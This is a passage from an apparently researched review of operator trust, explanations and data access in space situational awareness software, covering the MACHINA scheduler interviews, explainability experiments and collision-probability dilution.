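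The operators wanted to set the alerts themselves. Missed observations are routine, and most can wait until the next scheduled attempt, so an operator would mark the few that could not. If MACHINA missed one of those, the display would highlight it so that someone could assign another sensor, and would show when one had been assigned. The researchers thought an alert for several misses in a row might also be useful. This arrangement suits the expected-cost rule because operators would request alerts where a miss would do the most harm. Its weakness is that an operator who sees no alert can't tell whether the object was observed or nobody marked it.

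Clicking on an object would open a details window showing the telescope assigned to it, the local time and weather at that site, and the object's history and usual behaviour. An operator who saw cloud over the site could expect the observation to fail and arrange another. Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that the timeline and the details window would promote trust. The weather indicator would also usefully reduce trust when it showed that a particular part of the plan was unlikely to work.

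### Enablers and inhibitors

Fitzgerald and colleagues set out to describe what enables and inhibits trust, but they present their findings as needs and do not sort them into those two groups. The sorting in this table is therefore an interpretation, and the last column shows how closely each row follows the interviews.

| Likely enabler | Likely inhibitor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A preview of the schedule | Failures with no visible reason | An interviewee named both |
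| The objectives behind a schedule | A schedule of unknown origin | Interviewee's request; inhibitor inferred |
| An object's past manoeuvres and last observation | An anomaly with no history to compare it with | Interviewee's request; inhibitor inferred |
| Detection of real manoeuvres | Confusing two objects after a gap | An interviewee named both, the confusion as a fault of the current system |
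| A view of other sites' schedules | Sites working without knowledge of each other | Interviewees described both, the isolation as a fact of present work |
| The same confidence from fewer observations | Longer gaps between observations | Interviewees' request; inhibitor inferred |
| Priorities set by people | Priorities generated by MACHINA | An interviewee named both |

Enablers such as a preview, a rationale or an object's history would help an operator judge whether a particular output is right. Better manoeuvre detection would make MACHINA more trustworthy, but it would not help operators spot its remaining errors. An operator who keeps control of priorities has to trust MACHINA with less. A developer who only improved performance might end up with a popular tool whose users could not tell when to overrule it.

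### What MITRE's guide asks for

McDermott and colleagues tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust rather than greater trust". Their example is a landing system certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. Its design should show pilots that they shouldn't rely on it in stronger winds.

Their requirements for calibrated trust fall into three groups, one of which is about helping people understand the automation. Designers should make its faults predictable and show when people can rely on it, when they should watch it more closely and when its performance is unacceptable. They should also give the context of past failures. In one of the guide's examples, a targeting system displays that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. MACHINA might similarly show separate rates of wrong matches for isolated satellites and for satellites that are close together.

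To prevent under- and over-reliance, the software should show how it made a calculation or recommendation and which assumptions it used. It should also adapt to the needs of individual users and keep false alarms to a minimum. The advice on false alarms is incomplete, because a stricter detector also misses more real manoeuvres. The guide also requires that users be able to see where information came from, how certain it is and when it was last updated.

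The seven published MACHINA needs cover parts of this list, such as the rationale and an object's history, but they don't include a plain statement of where MACHINA performs badly. That could be among the 15 or so requirements that Fitzgerald and colleagues did not publish, or the interviewees may have known too little about MACHINA to ask for it. Much of the information already exists, because the user-developers measure how often the software makes wrong matches and record why intents fail. The interviewee who complained of failures with no obvious reason may have been asking for data that the testing team already had.

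### How much weight the interviews can bear

Experienced interviewees described these needs in connection with their own work, which is good evidence that the needs exist but not of how common they are. McDermott and colleagues call three to five interviewees per role the "bare minimum", and the GEODSS network had one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Accepts Upgrade to Deep-Space Telescope on Hawaii*, the Space Force has since upgraded the GEODSS telescopes in New Mexico and Hawaii, though not those on Diego Garcia, so some of that operator's experience may be with equipment that colleagues no longer use. The three user-developers were testing MACHINA as part of its development, so they probably knew it much better than an ordinary operator would.

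Some of the findings also follow the questions closely. The sample questions for the detachment cover what historical information people need and whether they ever set "tripwires or automated alerts", and both history and alerts appear among the results. The interviewees may well have wanted both, but they might not have raised them unprompted. Fitzgerald and colleagues don't report how many did, or how often the researchers agreed before they met to reach consensus. McDermott and colleagues describe an agreement figure as standard practice in formal research but unnecessary for most design work.

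MACHINA was in beta at the time, with much of its interface undecided. This was a good time to influence the design, but future users were commenting largely on a description, and people can be wrong about what they will use. An operator who insists on approving every schedule might, after a month of good ones, approve them without looking. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure reliance, which was not their aim. Researchers could measure it by giving operators schedules with planted faults and counting how many faults they caught with and without the preview and the rationale.

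The researchers were also close to the programme. Two of the four authors belonged to the Space Force and the Air Force. One of them, Justin Fletcher, had co-written an account of MACHINA's design, and the MACHINA team arranged access to the interviewees. These operators would have been hard to reach any other way, but they may have held back criticism. The researchers' ties to the programme are also a reason for some caution about the paper's favourable remark that the developers had worked closely with future users. The specific complaints are more believable because nobody involved had much to gain from inventing them.

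### MACHINA since the interviews

Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviewing each group again once MACHINA was in use. No such study appears to have been published. Later papers describe testing the software or connecting it to new sensors.

In 2025, Harris, Cabello and colleagues, again including Fletcher, described MACHINA as operational in *Decisive Mission Analysis Capability* and ran the actual software through ten simulated attacks on satellites. In each run, an uncatalogued object took roughly ten hours to climb from low orbit towards the geostationary belt, where many communications satellites are. MACHINA scheduled about 62 observations per run, the first after 8.4 minutes on average.

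Despite this, the simulated telescopes produced no usable observations of the object while it was in low orbit. It moved so fast that a long exposure smeared the background stars and a short one left the object too faint. Without recognisable stars, the software could not work out where the telescope had been pointing. MACHINA's first estimates of the orbit, from observations the researchers supplied at the start, were also weak. In nine of the ten runs, the estimate was not good enough to point a telescope located at an arbitrary site, although the site that made the observations could have found the object again for at least ten minutes. The estimates had no covariance, so an operator would not have seen how uncertain they were.

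Harris and colleagues tested MACHINA without operators, but the result supports what the interviewees asked for. MACHINA did well in every run if judged only by its timetable. An operator would have needed the record of missed observations to see that something was wrong, and the reason for them to know that a radar would probably do better than another telescope.

A second account from 2025 shows people still checking the work. De Vries, Golovich and colleagues, in *SDA with the PTD-R and GEOstare SV2 Nano-Satellites*, connected small satellites run by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to MACHINA's collection requests. Their software compares MACHINA's predicted position for the target with its own calculation and checks constraints such as the angle to the Sun. A person at the company that operates the satellites then reviews the commands before uploading them and vets the returned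 observations. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the system could later run by itself, perhaps with someone monitoring it. They do not report how often the reviewer changed a command or rejected an observation, which would be direct evidence of reliance.

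## Showing the reasons behind an output

Operators asked to see the reasons behind MACHINA's schedules, but people can want explanations that don't improve their decisions. Researchers have tested whether explanations help, mostly outside SSA, with people diagnosing spacecraft faults, keeping aircraft apart or reading medical images.

### What a reason can consist of

In SSA, a rationale can include any of the parts in this table. The examples are invented.

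| Part | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | This observation keeps custody of a satellite that has just manoeuvred | Whether the tool is doing the right job |
| Constraint | No telescope can see the target before 01:00 | Whether the obstacle is real and when it will pass |
| Features | A sudden change in orbital period led to the label "manoeuvre" | Whether the evidence fits that kind of event |
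| Confidence | 70% manoeuvre, 30% bad data | Whether to gather more evidence first |
| Rejected alternatives | Another telescope was free but would have had to drop a search | Whether the trade-off was acceptable |
| Preview | The rest of the night, played forward with a proposed change | What else the change would affect |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested a similar range of explanations on 286 people, with no explanation as a baseline. The range included feature importance (which inputs counted most), probability scores, decision trees, counterfactuals (what would have changed the output), plain-language reasons and similar past cases. The study was motivated by the lack of a standard test, which left researchers choosing explanations by intuition. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), who work on air traffic control, report that explanations chosen by intuition have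 not done better than showing none.

Listing the rejected alternatives is less useful if the operator can't see how close the decision was. Powell's *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation* presents a method for explaining the schedule of a satellite that photographs the Earth. The method calculates weights for the arguments that support or oppose each scheduled action, so an operator could see which actions were only narrowly included.

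The reasons shown for an output may be a record of what the software did or a reconstruction made afterwards. A scheduler that tests each request against a list of constraints can report which constraint the request failed. A classifier that combines thousands of small calculations has no such list, so a separate method has to estimate which inputs mattered. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) uses "transparency" for systems that people can inspect directly and "explainability" for reasons added afterwards.

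Reconstructed reasons can be wrong even when the output is right. Two common methods for reconstructing them are LIME, which varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the results, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs by how much each contributes. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested both on simulated faults in thrusters and reaction wheels. Both methods identified the right inputs when the fault was severe, but did worse when the fault was subtle or the classifier was poor. An operator would therefore get the least reliable reasons in the cases that are hardest to judge without them.

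### One rejected request

Suppose that near an equinox an operator in Hawaii asks for observations of a geostationary satellite at Hawaii's longitude, between midnight and 00:45. The satellite is in the Earth's shadow from 23:50 to 01:00, and telescopes detect satellites by reflected sunlight, so no telescope could make the observation. The scheduler rejects the request without giving a reason. The operator guesses that the local telescope is busy and sends the same request to New Mexico, where the scheduler rejects it again.

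One line naming the constraint would have made the second request unnecessary. If the display also shows when the shadow ends, the operator can ask for 01:00 instead. The telescope is due to search for new debris then, so the display should show that objective and its priority. A preview of the change shows that the satellite would be observed by 01:10 and the search would lose two of its 30 patches of sky. The operator decides this is a good trade and makes the change.

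The display that operators drew for Fitzgerald and colleagues included a weather indicator, but it would not have revealed the cause, because the sky over Hawaii was clear. Information about the site is useful, but it doesn't replace the software's reason for acting.

The software's actual reason can also be based on false information. For example, a scheduler might reject a request and display "telescope closed for maintenance" because nobody updated the record when the repair finished. The message accurately states why the scheduler rejected the request, but the telescope was available. Operators can catch the mistake only if they know the telescope's state or can check it.

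### Scheduling observations around questions

A scheduler can also choose observations to answer a specific question, so the reason for each observation is known from the start. Jaunzemis (2018), in *Predictive Sensor Tasking and Decision Support for Space Situational Awareness*, contrasts this with the usual approach of choosing observations that shrink covariances. Smaller covariances help predict close approaches, but they help less directly with questions such as why a satellite failed to reach its planned orbit. The operator has to work out whether a better estimate of an object's position would also help answer such a question, which Jaunzemis argues adds workload and makes the situation harder to follow.

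In one of his simulations, a satellite should have fired its engine to leave low orbit for a higher one. The possible causes of failure are an engine that did not start, an engine that exploded, a navigation fault, and a collision with one of three other objects. Each observation counts as evidence about these causes. Jaunzemis combines the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows some of it to remain uncommitted. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence about the engine puts 0.5 on an explosion, 0.1 on a failure to start, and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Then:

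belief(explosion) = 0.5

plausibility(explosion) = 1 − belief(not explosion) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Belief counts only the evidence for an explosion, while plausibility counts all evidence that does not contradict one. The gap between a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.9 shows the operator how much is still unknown, which a single probability would not show. If a telescope misses the satellite in poor viewing conditions, most of that evidence is assigned to neither its presence nor its absence, because the miss is weak evidence that the satellite isn't there.

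The scheduler also alternates between the opposing sides of each question when it plans observations, so that it does not settle on an early guess. In the simulated explosion, the first pieces of debris seemed to point to a collision. The scheduler then found the suspected object intact in its normal orbit, which ruled out a collision. Jaunzemis compared this with a simpler scheduler that always chose the observations expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The simpler scheduler stopped at the collision and treated the question as resolved, so a display showing only the remaining uncertainty would have made the wrong answer look settled.

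Jaunzemis then built a prototype that could schedule by question or by covariance, to test whether scheduling by question lowers workload and improves people's understanding of the situation. Participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and rated how well the prototype supported their thinking. Jaunzemis, Feigh and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering Applied to Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness*, call the evaluation preliminary and report that people could address the questions with both schedulers. This is evidence that the prototype was usable, but not that scheduling by question is better. The abstract refers to "operator ability" but doesn't identify the participants as SSA staff.

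### Diagnosing faults on a simulated spacecraft

Daphne is an AI assistant that suggests what has gone wrong on a spacecraft. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, divided 30 people into three groups, each using a version of Daphne with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, timed them, and used surveys to measure trust, workload, confidence and awareness of the situation.

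Participants performed better, trusted Daphne more, and reported more confidence and a better grasp of the situation when they had explanations. Daphne's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust, which would have risen and fallen with accuracy if it had been calibrated. However, an effect of accuracy was harder to detect than an effect of explanations, because each person tried Daphne both with and without explanations, while accuracy was compared across separate groups of about ten people.

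*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised experiment by the same team, compared basic explanations, which rated each diagnosis's likelihood in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Each session mixed cases where the diagnosis was fairly clear with cases where it was highly uncertain. All measures, including performance, trust and reliance, fell in the uncertain cases. The advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases.

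If Daphne was also wrong more often when it was uncertain, people were right to rely on it less, and their lower reliance is some evidence of calibration. The advanced explanations added both numbers and justifications, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Uncertainty is also easier for operators to handle than confident error, because two diagnoses at 55% and 45% give them an obvious reason to check, while a wrong diagnosis at 95% does not.

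Both experiments concerned faults on board a spacecraft, a quite different problem from tracking objects from the ground. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) also studied such faults in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, comparing explanations in a simulator where the situation kept changing. They measured performance, workload, trust, awareness of the situation and preference separately. A designer needs all five, because the explanation people like best may not help them most. Interfaces can be built before such measurements are made. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a prototype for supervising a group of satellites whose developers followed best practices from research on trust but left detailed analysis of its effectiveness for later.

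### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Cartocci and colleagues tested a visual explanation on 11 experts and 10 students at ENAC, a French school for controllers and pilots in Toulouse. The experts, mostly instructors, had an average of 15 years of operational experience, and the students were about to finish their training. An algorithm proposed turns to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other.

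The plain display showed the proposed routes, the orders to give and the minimum distance between aircraft. The heat map added the other routes the algorithm had tried, in green where aircraft stayed more than seven nautical miles apart and in red where they came closer. A controller could use it to check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long a turn could wait. Each person had a warm-up and then one measured scenario with each display.

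Participants were more willing to use the tool when it included the heat map (p = 0.048), and their workload was lower according to an index calculated from electrical activity in the brain (p = 0.034). In the published effect sizes, the heat map accounts for 7.2% and 1.6% of all the variation in the scores, most of which came from differences between people. It accounts for about 19% and 22% of the variation within each person. These effects are fairly large, but they come from only 21 people, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four outcomes. The heat map did not significantly change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

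Expertise affected willingness to use the tool more than the display did. It accounted for about 25% of the variation, with students more willing than experts. In interviews, the experts favoured the plain display, even though they said they needed better explanations from the tool before they could trust it. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hold their attention on one problem, and saw more use for it in training and planning. Operators scheduling a night of observations have more time than a controller with converging aircraft, so the experts' worry about speed may apply less to them. Clutter could still be a problem on a display that covers hundreds of objects.

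Lower workload could mean that controllers understood the proposal sooner, or that they checked it less. Cartocci and colleagues did not test whether people could spot a bad proposal, so their results fit either explanation.

### When a good reason supports bad advice

A visible reason can make people trust a tool more, understand it better and accept more of its correct advice, all without helping them notice when it is wrong. It may even make that harder, because a plausible reason can persuade someone to accept advice they would otherwise have questioned. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a tool makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 180 are right, and an operator responds as follows:

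| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 180 | 144 | 171 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 154 | 175 |

These invented figures show accuracy rising from 77% to 87.5%, although the operator now catches only four of the tool's 20 errors instead of ten. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, then:

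accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

When the tool is usually right, a modest rise in how often operators accept correct advice outweighs a large rise in how often they accept wrong advice. Showing the reasons prevents 27 needless rejections and lets through six more errors, so it is worthwhile if accepting an error does less than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true of a telescope schedule, where a mistake often means losing one observation, but it would not be true of a wrong all-clear before a collision. Reasons that helped operators judge when to trust the tool would lead them to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice.

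In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 images with the help of diagnostic software. The software gave its reasons in text, highlighted the parts of the image that influenced it, did both, or gave no explanation. Participants relied too much on the software when it gave only text, while text and highlighting together were the most useful. People did worse when the software gave the right answer but much of its explanation was wrong.

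People seem to treat the quality of an explanation as evidence about the answer. That works if good explanations tend to come with right answers, but not if the tool can produce a convincing paragraph for anything. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention a language model as a possible future interface to MACHINA. If such a model wrote the reasons itself instead of reporting the constraints the scheduler applied, its explanation of a bad schedule could be as fluent as its explanation of a good one.

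An explanation's style of reasoning can also matter. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, people classified images and texts with AI advice, and each person saw one of three styles. Inductive explanations, which generalise from examples, were the most persuasive and led people to over-rely on the AI even when it was wrong. A manoeuvre detector that showed five similar past manoeuvres would be using this style. The effects of the other two styles varied with the task and the AI's uncertainty, so neither is a dependable alternative. People in the experiment relied mainly on the image or text itself. An SSA analyst with only a few noisy observations has less evidence and might rely more on the explanation, though this appears to be untested.

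Defenders of explanations can reply that these results count only against particular designs. Text with highlighting did better than text alone, perhaps because a doctor could compare the stated reason with the part of the image it referred to. The reason in the rejected-request example is also much easier to check than "low expected value" would be, because anyone with the satellite's orbit can calculate when it enters the Earth's shadow.

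In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues try to improve the person's own judgement. They observe that people's skills often fail to improve, or even decline, when they rely on AI that gives informative explanations. They propose explaining the difference between the AI's answer and the one the person would probably have given. For example, an analyst who tends to read every jump in an orbit as a manoeuvre would see why a particular jump looks more like a wrong match. Better judgement should also help people spot the tool's errors, but an experiment would have to measure that separately.

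The evidence on accepting wrong advice comes from medicine and general classification tasks, not from SSA operators. Designers also have to decide when to show a reason. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier air traffic control research that found explanations were most valuable when controllers disagreed with the advice or had to document a decision, and often unnecessary when they agreed. Showing reasons only on disagreement would save time and keep the screen clear. But if faulty tracking data led the operator and the tool to the same mistake, the operator would not see the reason that might have exposed it.

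## Access to the data behind an output

An accurate reason for an output can still rest on faulty data, so an operator may also need to see the data or a good summary of them. An operator can't tell from a probability of collision (PoC) of one in 100,000 alone whether it is based on this morning's readings from three radars or on a single pass four days ago.

### What an operator may want to see

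The conjunction data message (CDM) that reports a PoC also contains much of the data behind it. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026) lists both objects' positions, velocities and covariances, their physical properties, information about the observations, and the modelling assumptions. NASA's analysts examine more data when they judge whether an orbit is sound. *CA Event Actionability* (Hejduk et al., 2018) lists the amount, spread and quality of the observations, the software settings, the statistics of the fit, and plots of the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the values predicted by the fitted orbit.

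| What the display shows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which sensors observed the object, and when | Whether the orbit depends on a single radar, which might be badly calibrated |
| Gaps in tracking | Whether the object had time to manoeuvre or change places with a neighbour unobserved |
| Residuals | Whether the measurements scatter around the fitted orbit or drift away from it |
| Covariance and its trend | Whether the PoC is changing because of the encounter or only because the data are improving |
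| Who supplied the data | Whether two reports are independent or rest on the same measurements |
| Recent and planned manoeuvres | Whether the prediction starts from an orbit the satellite has left or is about to leave |

Suppose a satellite's residuals scatter evenly around zero until Tuesday and then grow steadily. The satellite may have manoeuvred on Tuesday, or the software may have begun matching a neighbour's readings to it. The PoC alone would not indicate either. Interpreting a plot of the residuals takes training, and Hejduk et al. leave the final judgement to the analyst's expert opinion.

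The covariance can't replace the other items in the table. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) point out that doubtful tracking, badly chosen spans of data and poor space-weather forecasts add errors that the covariance does not fully reflect.

The supplier matters too, because two competent organisations can report different PoCs for the same conjunction. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* explains how this happens between NASA and the US military. The military leaves most orbit updates to software and saves manual work for failures and special cases. NASA protects only about 100 satellites, so its analysts can choose the tracking data by hand for every object that comes close to one. The result also depends on when each organisation generated its message. An owner who receives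 both figures needs this background to choose sensibly between them.

### Two ways for a collision probability to be low

Very uncertain positions can make a PoC low, just as very certain ones can. Analysts call this dilution. A simplified version of the PoC formula shows how it works:

PoC ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the objects' combined radius, d is now the predicted miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty of their relative position, equal in both directions. With a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 500 metres, the results are:

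| σ | R² / 2σ² | exp(−d² / 2σ²) | PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 354 m | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,000 m | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.97 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the middle case exceeds the common manoeuvre threshold of 10⁻⁴. At 100 metres, the PoC is low because the data are good enough that the prediction would have to be wrong by about five times its typical error for the objects to hit each other. At 2,000 metres, the data are so poor that the objects could be almost anywhere within several kilometres of each other. The PoC is low in this case because only a tiny share of those possibilities are collisions.

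Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know they are at opposite ends, we can be confident they aren't side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they probably aren't side by side either, but a look could show that they are.

In the third case, the predicted miss distance hardly affects the PoC, which would still be only 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ if the software predicted a direct hit instead of a 500-metre miss. For objects of this size, once σ is above about 707 metres, even a predicted direct hit gives a PoC below the threshold. Hejduk and Snow relay a similar thought experiment from critics of the PoC, who argue that a method is faulty if it can recommend doing nothing when the predicted miss distance is zero.

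The PoC is highest when σ equals d/√2, which is 354 metres here. As better data reduce σ below that value, the exponential term dominates and the PoC falls quickly towards zero. The PoC also falls, but slowly, as worse data raise σ above that value, because the first term then dominates.

*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) gives three conditions that the approximation requires: constant probability density across the disc where the objects would touch, Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors, and uncertainty that does not change during the encounter. The first requires R to be small compared with σ. In the 100-metre case, σ is only ten times R, and the formula gives a PoC about 3% too low. The encounter must also be short enough for both paths to be nearly straight, which Hejduk and colleagues say is true of most conjunctions outside the geosynchronous region.

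Equal uncertainty in both directions is the least realistic condition, because the real distribution is usually a long, thin ellipse. Suppose σ is 2,000 metres along the ellipse and 100 metres across it. If the 500-metre miss lies along the ellipse, the PoC is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, well above the threshold. If it lies across the ellipse, the PoC is about one in a billion. Turning the ellipse 20 degrees from the first position lowers the PoC to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, below the threshold. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) warns of this sensitivity, which is common in longer predictions. A display that gives the size of the uncertainty but not its direction therefore omits information that can determine whether the PoC is above the threshold.

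### What to do about a diluted event

A diluted PoC can still be right. If the covariance is realistic, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is a fair statement of the risk given what is known at the time. The two low figures differ in how much more data could change them. Suppose new tracking would cut σ from 2,000 metres to 100. Under the same assumptions, the new PoC would have about a 99% chance of being below the threshold and a 1% chance of being above it, in which case it would average about one in 800. That is a good reason to ask for another observation, but not to move the satellite yet. In the 100-metre case, another observation would almost never change the decision.

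The trend can also mislead an operator who sees only the PoC. Software usually finds a conjunction about a week ahead, when the covariances are large. The covariances shrink as the encounter gets closer, and the PoC of a harmless conjunction typically rises to a peak and then falls sharply. The three cases above roughly follow this pattern when read from bottom to top. The operator would see the PoC rise twelvefold and might move the satellite just before the risk disappeared. Hejduk and colleagues caution that real events are less orderly, because each update also changes the predicted miss distance.

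*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* notes that suppliers often add a margin of safety to their data. If they do this by enlarging the covariance, a PoC that is already diluted falls further, and the conjunction looks safer than it would without the margin.

One proposed remedy is the maximum PoC, which Alfano introduced in 2005. The software shrinks the covariance step by step, keeping the predicted miss distance and the shape of the ellipse fixed, and reports the highest PoC it finds. In the 2,000-metre case, that would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The name "maximum" is slightly misleading, because new tracking could also change the predicted miss distance. If it fell from 500 metres to 50, the peak would be a hundred times higher.

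NASA's team has argued against acting on these higher figures. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low, diluted PoC supports "no conclusion" about safety, but they recommend treating it like any other PoC when deciding whether to move a satellite. They argue that a manoeuvre has its own risks and needs positive evidence to justify it. They also point out that satellites already face a risk from debris too small to track. Hejduk and Snow estimate that such debris makes up about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite.

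The comparison with untracked debris is fairly weak, because nobody can ask for another look at an object that no sensor can see. Hejduk and Snow also make a better argument, that poor data make it hard to plan an avoidance manoeuvre well. The manoeuvre has to be larger to allow for the uncertainty, and the owner can't be sure that it makes the satellite safer.

Dilution changes the decision in only a few events per satellite each year. Hejduk and Snow examined the CDMs that NASA received from October 2018 to December 2023. One day before closest approach, satellites at 600 to 800 km averaged about 43 diluted events each per year. The PoC was below the threshold and its peak above it in only 1.1 of these, about the same as the number of events already over the threshold. At 350 to 500 km, where drag makes prediction harder, there were 3.5 such diluted events and 7.8 already over the threshold.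 A much stricter rule, which required the three-sigma ellipse to stay clear of the disc where the objects would touch, flagged 78 events per satellite per year in the higher band and 247 in the lower one. An owner could investigate one to four extra events a year individually, but few could move a satellite 247 times.

### Judging a source and deciding to rely on it

A small covariance is reassuring only if the data behind it are sound. *A multi-agent trust framework for fusing subjective opinions with imperfect understanding* (Wilkins, Cvijic and Faber, 2024) distinguishes between how trustworthy a source is, given the evidence, and whether a person decides to trust it. That decision, which is close to reliance, also depends on the person's experience, their willingness to take risks and the consequences of being wrong.

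In one example, Country A predicts a conjunction between its own satellite and one of Country B's, and Country B then supplies its own orbit for that satellite. Country B probably knows its planned manoeuvres, which Country A's sensors can't observe in advance, but Country A can't easily check how Country B produced the orbit. Country A has to decide whether to use one of the orbits, combine them, or compare them. Comparing them first seems wise. If the two orbits differ by far more than their covariances allow, at least one is wrong, and averaging them would hide the error.

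Wilkins and colleagues note that operators usually find faults only after software has turned the raw measurements into tracks. A well-calibrated telescope can still produce misleading data when two satellites appear so close together that the software swaps their labels. Another telescope at a different angle may separate them easily. Wilkins and colleagues therefore want to assess trust for each observation and not just for each sensor, because correctly rating the telescope as reliable would not help operators spot the swapped labels.

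By the time an analyst discovers the swapped labels, the bad readings may already have affected two orbit estimates and several collision warnings. To correct them, the analyst needs a record that links each warning to the observations behind it, which a list of approved suppliers doesn't provide.

The framework also separates the quality of data from their value for a particular use. A three-day-old orbit might be good enough to point a wide-view telescope but not to decide on a manoeuvre. Like Jaunzemis's method, the framework records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, so it would distinguish the two low PoCs in the worked example. An opinion on whether the objects will collide would be mostly disbelief at 100 metres and mostly uncertainty at 2,000 metres.

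### The case against showing everything

Putting every input on a single display can leave people too little time to take it in, so that relevant information goes unused, as Ianni warns in *Human-system interfaces for space cognitive awareness* (2008). When the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied how people in Air Force space operations made decisions, it repeatedly heard, "We do not want more tools!" Ianni explains that analysts were spending effort on finding their way around separate programs and combining the results in their heads, which left less for the decision itself. They might still have welcomed more data inside a good tool.

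Two experiments from 2016 on a simulated military search task support the warning. In the first, 24 civilian employees of a US Army laboratory sent units across a map to capture hidden targets. They received one, five or nine reports about each target's position. Half of the reports were correct and the rest were off by one square, so combining several could often locate the target. Capture times averaged 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were not statistically significant. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports were useful, but the participants did not benefit from them.

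The second experiment used 28 pairs of students and two sources of reports, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Captures took 11.2 seconds on average when the display labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were reversed. Only the reversed labels made a statistically significant difference. This suggests that mislabelling the source of data on an SSA display can do more harm than correct labelling does good, although swapping 90% and 10% is an extreme error.

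Some pairs could also see all of each other's information. They were not significantly faster than the others, and they reported less trust in their partners (3.4 versus 3.8 on a four-point scale) and a poorer understanding of the situation. Perhaps they had more chances to second-guess each other. Lower trust isn't always bad, but here it brought no measurable improvement.

New targets appeared every 15 seconds in the first experiment and every 18 seconds in the second. An analyst with two days to study a conjunction can read far more than these participants could, so the results probably apply better to a crew watching many satellites at once or to an analyst with dozens of CDMs waiting.

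### Layered detail and displays built around the work

Designers can reply that operators need access to the data but don't need to see everything at once. The first layer would show the result and whether the data are good enough to support it, and a click would open the rest, like the details window that operators drew for MACHINA. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed, recommends a similar order. It says owners should use the probability of collision as their main measure, filter the many conjunction data messages they receive, and examine the supporting data for conjunctions whose probability is above the threshold or seems likely to exceed it.

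A simple filter on the PoC would discard the 2,000-metre case before anyone saw its covariance, so the first layer needs to show when the PoC is diluted. The commercial service Satcat does this. Its *Pc Dilution* describes how the service identifies such conjunctions and reports the maximum PoC beside the ordinary one. Satcat's recommendations also separate risk from "actionability", which it defines as whether the data support a decision. An operator could then see at a glance whether a low-risk rating rests on good or poor data.

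If each tool has its own layers, the operator still has to move between programs. Ianni proposes "work-centred" systems, which arrange information around a decision instead of around the software that produced it. Ianni reports that these systems have helped users decide faster and reach fewer wrong conclusions, and suggests that this is because they simplify the work. The first one built for SSA, STEED, combined satellite data, space weather, close approaches, radio interference and intelligence reports for analysts assessing threats to satellites. Its developers delivered it in December 2007 for use at the US military's space operations centre.

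Ecological displays also show what the situation allows, so people can see the limits on their choices without calculating them. Oryschak (2020), in *Specifying Space Defense Operator Interfaces through the Application of Cognitive Systems Engineering*, built a prototype for people defending a satellite against another spacecraft. He interviewed four Air Force space operators and worked from their goals to the decisions they had to make, then to 64 pieces of information they needed for those decisions. He could trace every item on the screen to a decision, which gave him a reason to leave other items out.

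The prototype's goals panel shows the distance to the other spacecraft, the remaining fuel, how well the satellite's sensor covers its target, and how close the other spacecraft is to being a threat. Panels for the satellite's equipment show a row of status icons and open to give details. Operators can choose a manoeuvre by the result they want, such as more distance, and then drag a timeline forward to see how the manoeuvre would affect fuel and coverage. This lets them see, without working through the orbital mechanics, that a safer position would sacrifice too much of the mission.

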